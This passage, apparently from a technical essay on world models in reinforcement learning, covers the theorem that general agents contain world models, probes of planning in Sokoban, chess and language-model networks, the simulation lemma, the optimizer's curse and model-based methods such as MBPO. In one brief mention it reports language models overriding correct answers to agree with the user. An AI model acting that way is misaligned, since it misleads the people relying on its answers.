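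One reply is to write rules only about acts that the robot can check, but those rules cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. Another is to limit the total risk. If the robot is allowed a total risk of 1% over a hundred trips, each trip can carry a risk of about 0.01%, so the robot has to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. The robot would need thousands of trips to learn the difference from experience.

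## Whether capable agents contain a predictive model

A limit on the risk of each trip helps only if the robot can estimate that risk. A Q-learner's table contains no such estimate. But most agents now use neural networks instead of tables, and a network can learn to predict falls even if nobody trained it to. If every capable agent learns to make such predictions, designers who follow Brooks and leave out the model will get one anyway.

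Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's influential 1970 theorem establishes much less than the title of their paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, as Richens and colleagues point out. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model in which the action for each state stands for that state. But the policy can assign the same action to every state. A delivery robot that takes the corridor whatever it observes would then count as a model of the warehouse, though nobody could learn anything about the warehouse from its policy.

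### A theorem about agents with many goals

The theorem that Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 sets a higher standard. A world model has to give the environment's transition probabilities to within a stated error. The theorem says that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, anyone who can question it can calculate those probabilities from its choices. It makes these assumptions:

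- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and there is a way to get from every state to every other. The agent can see which state it is in.
- A simple goal asks for a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal chains such sub-goals in order, and its depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the chain. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.
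- The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness. Its training and its internal design make no difference.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could have. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and the failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

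The estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ then satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/45} \approx 0.105$ when $n = 51$, and at most $\sqrt{0.5/180} \approx 0.053$ when $n = 201$. For the delivery robot's 10% chance of falling on the ramp, the limits are 6.3 and 3.2 percentage points. The ramp and the corridor are equally good choices when the chance of falling is 6.7%, so only the robot that can handle the deeper goals ($n = 201$) is sure to contain an estimate above that threshold.

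An agent can perform poorly on its goals and still contain a good model if the goals are long enough. With $\delta = 0.9$, the agent needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, and the limit for $P = 0.5$ is again 0.105 when $n = 451$.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 201$ may be off by 3.3 in 1,000, so it may treat the event as impossible. A competent robot therefore need not know the risk of a rare accident, which is often the risk its owner most wants to limit.

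### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose an engineer wants to know what chance of a fall is implicit in the delivery robot's policy. She gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- flash the left lamp, then make 25 trips up the ramp with at most $k$ falls
- flash the right lamp, then make 25 trips up the ramp with more than $k$ falls

The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, because the robot must be able to go for repairs and come back after a fall. Since the robot can't change how often it falls, it can only pick the more likely alternative, and the lamp shows its choice. The engineer repeats the question with different values of $k$.

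| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ falls | Chance of more than $k$ falls | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 93% | right |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | right |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | left |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | left |

With 25 trips, a robot that always picks the likelier alternative changes lamps at $k = 2$, so the engineer estimates the chance of a fall at 2/25, or 8%. With 100 trips, the robot changes lamps at $k = 10$, and the estimate is exactly 10%. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ has to change lamps at the same values of $k$. For example, at $k = 2$ with 25 trips, flashing the right lamp would give it a 46% chance of success, but it needs at least nine-tenths of the other lamp's 54%, or about 48%.

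Each trip adds two sub-goals, going up the ramp and then falling or not falling, and the lamp adds one more. So 25 trips make a goal of depth 51, and 100 trips make one of depth 201. The engineer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state without looking inside the robot. The proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't need to be good at every goal up to depth $n$.

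Savage's theorem doesn't require an agent's probabilities to be accurate, and Richens and colleagues note that a theorem of that kind may assign beliefs even to a policy that acts at random. Their own theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which ties its choices to the real probabilities. They also give a version in which the agent's choices fit its own model, whether or not that model is accurate, and the same procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs.

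### A test in a small environment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of training, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then queried the agents and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

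| Maximum depth setting | Average error, 500 training steps | Average error, 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The error shrank as the agents got better at longer goals, roughly as the theorem predicts. It hardly changed beyond a depth of 50, perhaps because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on $\delta$. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

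These agents, however, had each learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but it provides no evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one.

### Myopic, random and partly blind agents

The theorem does not hold for myopic agents. If the goal is to deliver the parcel at the next step, the robot only has to know which action is more likely to succeed. It would choose the same action whether the chances were 90% and 60% or 9% and 6%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices do not bound any transition probability. An engineer can estimate a probability by asking about repeated outcomes, as with the 25 trips, but this requires a goal with many steps. Brooks's toy cars, which reacted to whatever was near them at that moment, are therefore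 consistent with the theorem.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and that it can see the state. A robot that acts at random could flash each lamp half the time. It would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices would reveal nothing, so the extended theorem requires $\delta$ to be below 0.5. The theorem's error bounds are also looser. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.19 with 25 repetitions and 0.08 with 100.

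The result for agents that can't see the state is odd because it covers even a robot whose sensors give the same reading everywhere, so that it never knows where it is or whether it has fallen. Such a robot can still do as well as possible on these goals by flashing the right lamp and then moving at random, since it has unlimited time and will go up the ramp eventually. It only needs to know the chance of a fall, so that it can choose the lamp. As Cifuentes acknowledges, the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal while knowing nothing about its surroundings. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false.

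The extension's most useful part may be its simpler goals. The goal "at most two falls in 25 trips" covers 326 different sequences of falls and safe trips, but Cifuentes shows that goals with just two sequences are enough. The engineer can ask the robot either to flash left and fall on its next trip, or to flash right and make $m$ safe trips in a row. If the chance of falling is 10%, 21 safe trips in a row (10.9%) are more likely than one fall, but 22 (9.8%) are less likely. A robot that always picks the more likely alternative will therefore flash right when $m$ is 21 and left when $m$ is 22, from which the engineer can infer that the chance of a fall is between 9.9% and 10.3%. An agent's choices can thus reveal a good model even if the agent hasn't mastered elaborate goals, though it still has to be reliable on quite long ones.

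### New goals and new environments

In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent keeps performing well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model, which describes what causes what. The 2025 theorem assumes only that the agent can handle new goals in an environment that stays the same, and Richens and colleagues conclude that this takes strictly less knowledge.

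Suppose the delivery robot's ramp has a warning lamp that comes on whenever the floor is wet. Transition probabilities show that a wet floor and a lit lamp tend to occur together, which is enough to plan any trip, but not whether the water turns on the lamp or the lamp makes the floor wet. If someone unplugs the lamp, the floor can still be wet, but a robot with only the model required by the 2025 theorem could wrongly predict that it is dry.

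### What the theorem leaves open

Both theorems concern what information a policy contains. They don't show that the agent uses this information to plan, a limit Richens and colleagues acknowledge for their own result. A robot could in principle store a separate answer to each of the engineer's questions, such as "left lamp for two falls in 25 trips", and look up the right one. The engineer could infer an 8% chance of falling from these answers, even though the robot had never represented that chance or predicted a fall.

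The theorem is still a problem for Brooks, who wanted to avoid the difficulty of building a model. If a policy that succeeds at many long goals contains all the information in an accurate model, training the policy must be at least as hard as learning the model. In an environment too complicated to model, no agent could be sure of meeting the theorem's standard on long goals. Brooks could reply that useful robots don't have to meet that standard. Nobody has shown that robot policies for cleaning kitchens or folding laundry meet it, so we can't conclude from the theorem that they contain accurate models.

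Richens and colleagues hope that engineers will be able to extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The current procedure is too slow for that in large environments, because each transition probability needs its own series of questions. Researchers who can inspect the network's internals can find out more directly what it contains and test whether those contents affect what the agent does.

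### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. This makes it valuable to look ahead before each push. The 2025 theorem assumes that an agent can always return to an earlier state, so it doesn't apply to Sokoban.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban through 250 million steps of model-free reinforcement learning. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It has memory and no built-in model or search, but networks of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences,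 and lets them influence its actions.

The researchers looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers, or activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict its own moves. On a map of the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

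Bush and colleagues also watched the routes develop. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, its predictions of its later moves became more accurate. The agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time appeared during training along with the plans. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist, because it comes mostly from examples like the blocked route.

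A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers altered its activations to remove the short route from the plan and point the agent towards the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

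| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random changes of similar size | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random changes of similar size | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent's moves depend on these plans, but the network may either predict what its moves will do or have just learned what good routes look like. To find out which, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a similar network. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. They classed 59 channels as holding such paths. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share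 of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels, by 41.3%.

The weights that connect these channels extend a path one square at a time. If a box is due to move right from one square, the weights activate the next square to the right, where the push would leave it. They therefore encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it. When there are two possible routes, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

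Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to change what the network could do. It had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it hold longer paths together and solve a 40-by-40 level. They also found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce a predictive model and a way of planning with it. The model is partial, though, and specific to pushing boxes around a grid. The network's design helped, because its memory has the same layout as the board and the network repeats its calculations before each move. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

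### Winning moves that Leela finds and doesn't play

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. It normally uses a tree search, but its network can also choose a move alone, in a single pass through 15 layers. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead within that pass. They studied puzzles with one clearly winning line of three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. Altering the activations for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on whether the network played the right first move. Probes could often read the third move from the network's activations on the puzzle's starting position.

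Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether this foresight determines which move the network plays. They worked out which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the final output was a different move.

The researchers collected 8,648 such positions, all puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The same filters gave 23,601 positions that the network solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. In 45.6% of the 8,648 positions, the winning line ended in checkmate, and about half of these were mates in two moves.

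Sandmann and colleagues then looked for the cause of the mistakes.

The network still used its look-ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve, but something else outweighed the result. Probes identified the third move in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved. In one puzzle, cutting one connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

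In 97.0% of the positions, the network's value head, which estimates the result of the game, rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move the network played.

Training would not have taught the network this mistake either. Leela, like AlphaZero, trains on the results of its own search, so the researchers ran that search on the puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. The network had probably never seen these positions in training, but if it had, training would have pushed it towards the right answer.

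A tendency to play safe seems to have outweighed the look-ahead. In 87.3% of the positions, the winning line involved giving up material, such as a knight or a queen, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The late layers also put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

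That figure probably overstates how much of the problem was suppressed knowledge. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a network that sacrifices more readily will find some new solutions. The network gained 519 puzzles with the change, but failed 129 that it used to solve. The researchers found overridden solutions in several Leela networks, but tested the causes in only one.

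The habit is useful in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268, while the version without the last layer had 1,670. Most chess positions don't contain a winning sacrifice, and a player that kept trying sacrifices would lose. The network has apparently learned when caution usually works, and stays cautious in those positions even when its look-ahead has found a checkmate.

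### Planning inside language models

Language models write one token at a time, and their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next one, but they might still prepare for later words. In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey traced how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". By the end of that line, the model's activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different second line that led up to "habit".

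The intended rhyme therefore influenced the words before it, which is a form of planning. The evidence is narrower than for the Sokoban player. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations of language models rest on tests with particular prompts, while an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input. The model was also predicting only its own text, so the result doesn't show that a language model can predict the effects of deleting a file.

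Activations can also contain information about later words without any planning. In 2024 Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguished two explanations for this information. A model might compute something now only because it will help predict later words, or the information that helps with the present word might also happen to help with later ones. They found clear evidence of the first in a model trained on an artificial task. Their results for ordinary text fitted the second better, although computation done only for later words increased with model size.

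Researchers have also found that models trained only on lists of moves in board games represent the position on the board. Richens and colleagues don't count this as a world model in their sense, because a representation of the current position doesn't include what each move would lead to. A model can represent the position without being able to predict how a move would change it, just as a person can recognise a chess position without knowing the rules.

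Language models can also override correct answers, much as Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which the middle layers contained the right answer and later layers replaced it, either because the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. Nobody has established whether the same happens with plans or solutions to mathematical problems.

### Having a prediction and choosing by it

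Brooks was right that designers don't have to program a model into an agent. The Sokoban player started without one and outplayed agents that started with one. But it learned part of a model and needed that part to play well. The 2025 theorem shows that, within its assumptions, an agent can't reliably achieve many long goals without some accurate information about what its actions lead to. Most of today's broad policies, including those for household robots, fall between these cases. They may contain good models, poor ones, or a large collection of habits, and researchers would have to inspect each policy to find out.

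Showing that an agent contains a prediction and showing that it uses the prediction to choose require separate evidence. The engineer with the lamps could establish that the delivery robot's policy contains an estimate of a 10% chance of falling. To establish that the robot avoids the ramp because of that estimate, she would have to change the estimate inside the robot and see whether the robot's route changes, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player. Even then, the result might not hold in every situation. Leela's look-ahead, for example, affects its moves in thousands of puzzles, but a habit outweighs it in thousands of others.

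This gives explicit planning an advantage that doesn't depend on having a better model. When Sandmann and colleagues let Leela use its normal tree search, it found the winning moves it had missed, given enough time, because the search tries moves and compares the positions they lead to. The network's habit still steered the search toward other moves first, so finding the winning move took more search than it would have with the preceding layer's probabilities.

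## What errors in the model do to choices

Leela's search could correct its network because it used the exact rules of chess. A delivery robot has to search a learned model, which is wrong in places. The errors harm the robot's choices in two ways. They accumulate over the steps of a long prediction, and the search tends to pick plans that the model overrates.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model predicts rewards correctly, but in each state it puts up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. The misplaced fraction is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If a robot at the foot of the ramp puts its chance of falling at 2% when it is really 10%, that fraction is 0.08.

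The simulation lemma limits how wrong such a model can be about the value of a policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002. Let $V$ be the policy's true value, $\hat V$ its value according to the model, and $\Delta$ the largest gap between the two in any state. Both values equal the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The rewards cancel when we subtract, which leaves

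$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\hat P(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s)\big]\, \hat V(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, \big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big]$$

The first sum is the effect of one wrong prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes the average value by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the average gap at the next state, which can't exceed $\Delta$. Therefore

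$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible value is 10 and the error is at most 0.9. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 makes the planning horizon ten times as long and raises the highest possible value to 100, but the limit on the error grows 110-fold, to 99.

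The second figure is too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain. The derivation lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, and over more than a hundred steps this adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability is still in the right place, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. Their limit is

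$$\Delta \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This bound allows an error of 0.83 out of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 49.7 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. No smaller bound holds without further assumptions, because some models have errors this large. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of stopping for good. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the machine's true value is 100, but its value under the model is 50.3.

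An agent that follows the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the model's error in value, because the model may underestimate the policy that is actually best and overestimate the chosen one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a model that misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step can cause a loss of up to 99.5 out of 100. Most models do much better, since their errors partly cancel or move probability between states of similar value, but the lemma alone doesn't guarantee this.

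The lemma also assumes that the error is below $\varepsilon$ in every state, but training keeps it low only in the kinds of state that appear in the data. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for this situation, which adds a term for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy used to collect the data. A planner departs from that policy because it is searching for a better one.

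### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose ten routes are each worth 6, and the robot's estimate of each is off by an independent random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the robot takes the route with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54. On average, the robot therefore predicts about 7.54 for a route that is worth 6.

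The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). The overstatement grows with the number of options, from 0.85 for three to about 3.2 for a thousand. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average overstatement with three options at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper's figures were less than half as large because of a mistake in the simulation.

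*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a model looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. More data makes the overstatement smaller, but *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of being too optimistic doesn't go to zero as the sample grows.

The overstatement alone does not make the choice worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, points out that regret (the value lost by not choosing the best option) depends only on which option someone picks, not on its estimated value. The robot with ten equal routes therefore has no regret, even if it overestimates the route it picks.

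The robot does lose when it chooses between uncertain options and one it knows well. Suppose the corridor is worth 6, which the robot knows exactly, and each ramp is worth 5, which it can only estimate, with the same noise as before. With one ramp, the estimate exceeds 6 about 16% of the time, and the robot wrongly takes the ramp. With ten ramps, at least one estimate exceeds 6 about 82% of the time. With a hundred, the robot almost always takes a ramp, although each estimate is as accurate as before.

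Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. If the robot's prior is that ramps are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule moves each estimate four-fifths of the way back to 5. An estimate of 8 becomes 5.6, and the robot stays in the corridor. The correction needs a sensible prior, though, and even then a rare ramp that was really worth 7 would almost never get an estimate high enough for the robot to choose it.

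### How a search finds the model's mistakes

In planning, the errors are worse than random noise because they cluster in states where the model has little data, and a search can steer towards those states. Suppose the robot's records contain thousands of trips along floors and none over the edge of the loading dock. Its model may have learned that driving forwards always moves the robot forwards, and so predict that it can cross the gap to the next building in two seconds. Testing the model on recorded trips doesn't reveal this error, because none of them goes over the edge, but a planner looking for the fastest route will find it.

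Researchers call this model exploitation. The cross-entropy method is prone to it because it samples each new round of plans around the best plans of the last one, so a single overrated plan can attract the rest of the search. Searching harder helps when the model is perfect, but with a flawed model it also gives the planner more chances to find a flaw. (The same thing happens with flaws in the objective, which an agent can exploit even if its model is perfect.)

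A quantilizer would limit the damage here too, because its bound also applies to how much a model overstates a plan's value. However, most work on model error still has the agent maximise, and changes the model or how much the agent relies on it.

### Short rollouts from real states

If errors accumulate with each simulated step, an agent can simulate fewer steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built an influential algorithm on this idea, called model-based policy optimization or MBPO. It repeats four steps:

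1. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store what happens.
2. Train several neural networks on the stored data to predict the next state and reward.
3. Pick stored states at random and roll out the current policy from each for $k$ steps in the model.
4. Train the policy on these simulated steps, with a standard model-free method called soft actor-critic (SAC).

A task might last 1,000 steps while $k$ is 1 or 15. MBPO simulates many short rollouts from situations the agent has actually been in, instead of a few long ones from the start of the task. The value function estimates the rewards that follow the last simulated step, so the agent still takes distant rewards into account. The Dreamer agents start their imagined rollouts from recorded situations for similar reasons.

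Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with five other methods on simulated robots that had to learn to move. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC without a model couldn't match this even when it updated its policy as often as MBPO did, so the data generated by the model helped.

On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule gradually raised the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15, but keeping $k$ at 1 preserved much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but training on 200-step rollouts worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. To check for model exploitation in the hopping task, the researchers compared a trained policy's returns in the model with its returns in the real environment. The two were highly correlated. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate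 the real returns, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate them.

The theory behind MBPO is less convincing than the results. Its first bound on the error is so pessimistic that the best choice is $k = 0$, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues then measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more data, and a bound that allows for this can favour some use of the model. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the bounds apply to random environments, while the experiments used deterministic ones. Total variation is of little use there because a model that puts the robot a millimetre from its true position gives the true position no probability, and so has the maximum error of 1. Fan and Ramadge use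 ordinary distance instead and find that error rises with the length of the rollout, which supports keeping rollouts short but not the original argument for doing so.

With short rollouts, an agent loses some of the advantages of having a model. It can't check a long plan from start to finish, and it can only start rollouts from states it has already reached. It relies on the value function to estimate everything beyond the last step, and it has to retrain that function when its goal changes.

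### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

MBPO trains several networks because an agent can use their disagreement to tell where the model lacks data. Each network trains on a different random sample of the records. The networks make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions often differ where they have to extrapolate.

Comparing the networks' predictions separates two kinds of uncertainty. If all the networks predict a 10% chance of a fall on the ramp, the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which further trips won't reduce. If their estimates for a new ramp range from 1% to 60%, they haven't been trained on enough data about it. MBPO uses this disagreement by picking a network at random for each simulated step, so a policy that relies on one network's mistake does badly whenever another network makes the prediction.

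A planner can also subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \text{average predicted value} - \lambda \times \text{spread of the predictions}$$

Suppose five networks value the route over the loading dock at 9, 9, 8, 5 and 4, and all value the corridor at 6. The dock averages 7, so without a penalty the planner takes it. The standard deviation of the dock's values is 2.1, so subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation, with $\lambda = 1$, lowers its score to 4.9. The corridor still scores 6, so the planner takes it instead. In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues used a similar penalty in MOPO, an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings and so can't discover its mistakes by trying actions.

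Another option is to stop simulating when the networks disagree. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why using one rollout length for all states can fail. In their maze, the model was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. A learner that used the same rollout length everywhere never settled on a good policy, while one that used shorter rollouts where errors were large did better than both that learner and a model-free one. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, end each rollout when disagreement in the ensemble passes a threshold. They report that, on standard simulated robots, their method learned from less data and reached better final performance than MBPO, which they still regarded as the state of the art for agents of this type.

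Methods that penalise disagreement between networks can fail when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. Five networks with the same design and overlapping training data may all wrongly predict that a robot can drive across a gap, and because they agree, the penalty is zero. The penalty steers the planner away from predictions on which the networks differ, but the planner still favours plans for which they all make the same optimistic mistake.

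Someone also has to choose $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ below about 0.48, the robot in the example still drives off the dock. With a large $\lambda$, it avoids anything unfamiliar, including good routes it could learn about safely. It may help to reverse the penalty while an agent is still exploring, so that it goes where the networks disagree, because it would learn most there.

### Planning for the worst model

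Worst-case planning replaces the single model with a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models that the evidence doesn't rule out. The agent values each action by the model in which it turns out worst:

$$a = \arg\max_a \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} V_M(a)$$

If the robot knows only that its chance of falling on the ramp is between 2% and 15%, the ramp is worth between 8.8 and 1. The robot chooses by the worst case, which is 1, so it takes the corridor. As long as the set of models contains the true one, the robot can expect at least as much value as it counted on. Averaging over the models doesn't guarantee this.

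The robot gives up value when the world is less dangerous than the worst case it plans for. If the true chance of a fall is 2%, it loses 2.8 on every trip. The loss can grow over many steps, because planners usually assume the worst at each step separately so that a version of Bellman's equation still holds. Suppose a route has ten ramps, each with a fall risk between 2% and 15%. The planner calculates a 20% chance of getting through without a fall, which is right only if every ramp has a 15% risk. If each had a 10% risk, the chance would be 35%. Widening the set of models makes it less likely to leave out the true one, but may make every action look bad.

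An agent can also be more or less cautious. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) describes a chooser who imagines that a malevolent Nature multiplies the odds of disappointing outcomes by $1 + \beta$. When $\beta = 0$, the chooser maximises expected utility. In the limit as $\beta$ grows, it considers only the worst outcome.

The robot that wrongly puts the chance of a fall at 2% is using odds of 1 to 49. The routes are equally good at odds of 1 to 14, so the robot switches to the corridor once $1 + \beta$ exceeds 3.5. Its caution then makes up for the error in its model. But a robot that was right about the 2% would make the same switch and do worse as a result. More protection always means giving up more potential gain, and the best $\beta$ for a robot depends on how wrong its model is, which the robot doesn't know.

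### Models that are right only about value

The derivation of the simulation lemma suggests a different remedy. In the first sum, each error in a probability is multiplied by the value of the next state. If the model predicts that the robot will stop at bay 3 when it will stop at bay 4, its total variation error is 1, the maximum, but if both bays are worth 10, the error in value is zero. By contrast, an error of eight percentage points in the probability of a fall raised the estimated value of the ramp from 4 to 8.8.

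Developers can train a model to be accurate only about things that affect value. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues called a model value-equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if Bellman's equation gives the same results in the model as in the world. MuZero's training follows this idea, since its hidden states only have to yield the right rewards, values and move probabilities.

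*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates an option's final reward without simulating the steps in between. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each simulated step has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then after $H$ steps simulation can be wrong by up to $H\varepsilon$, capped at 1, plus any error in scoring the result. With 20 steps and an error of 2% each, the steps alone can contribute an error of 0.4. A direct predictor has only its own error, and if the agent chooses the option it rates highest, the reward falls short of the best available by at most twice that error. If the best option's reward exceeds the next best by more than twice the predictor's error, the agent is sure to pick it.

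These bounds favour direct prediction only if its error is smaller, and they don't show that it is. On a trip of 20 steps, a robot that predicts each step gets 20 observations to learn from, while one that learns only from the final reward gets a single number. Janner and colleagues argue similarly about planners whose intermediate predictions don't have to match anything the agent could observe. These planners can eventually perform as well as model-free agents, but they may need more data than other model-based agents because they aren't trained to predict each observation.

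A value-equivalent model is also guaranteed to be accurate only for the policies and value functions in its set. It may not suit a new goal, and a search that goes outside the set can exploit the model's errors, as with any other model.

### A more accurate model that planned worse

A small experiment suggests that trying to reduce these problems by using the model with the lowest prediction error can go wrong. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduced part of the work on LeWorldModel, the JEPA that pushes its encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution.

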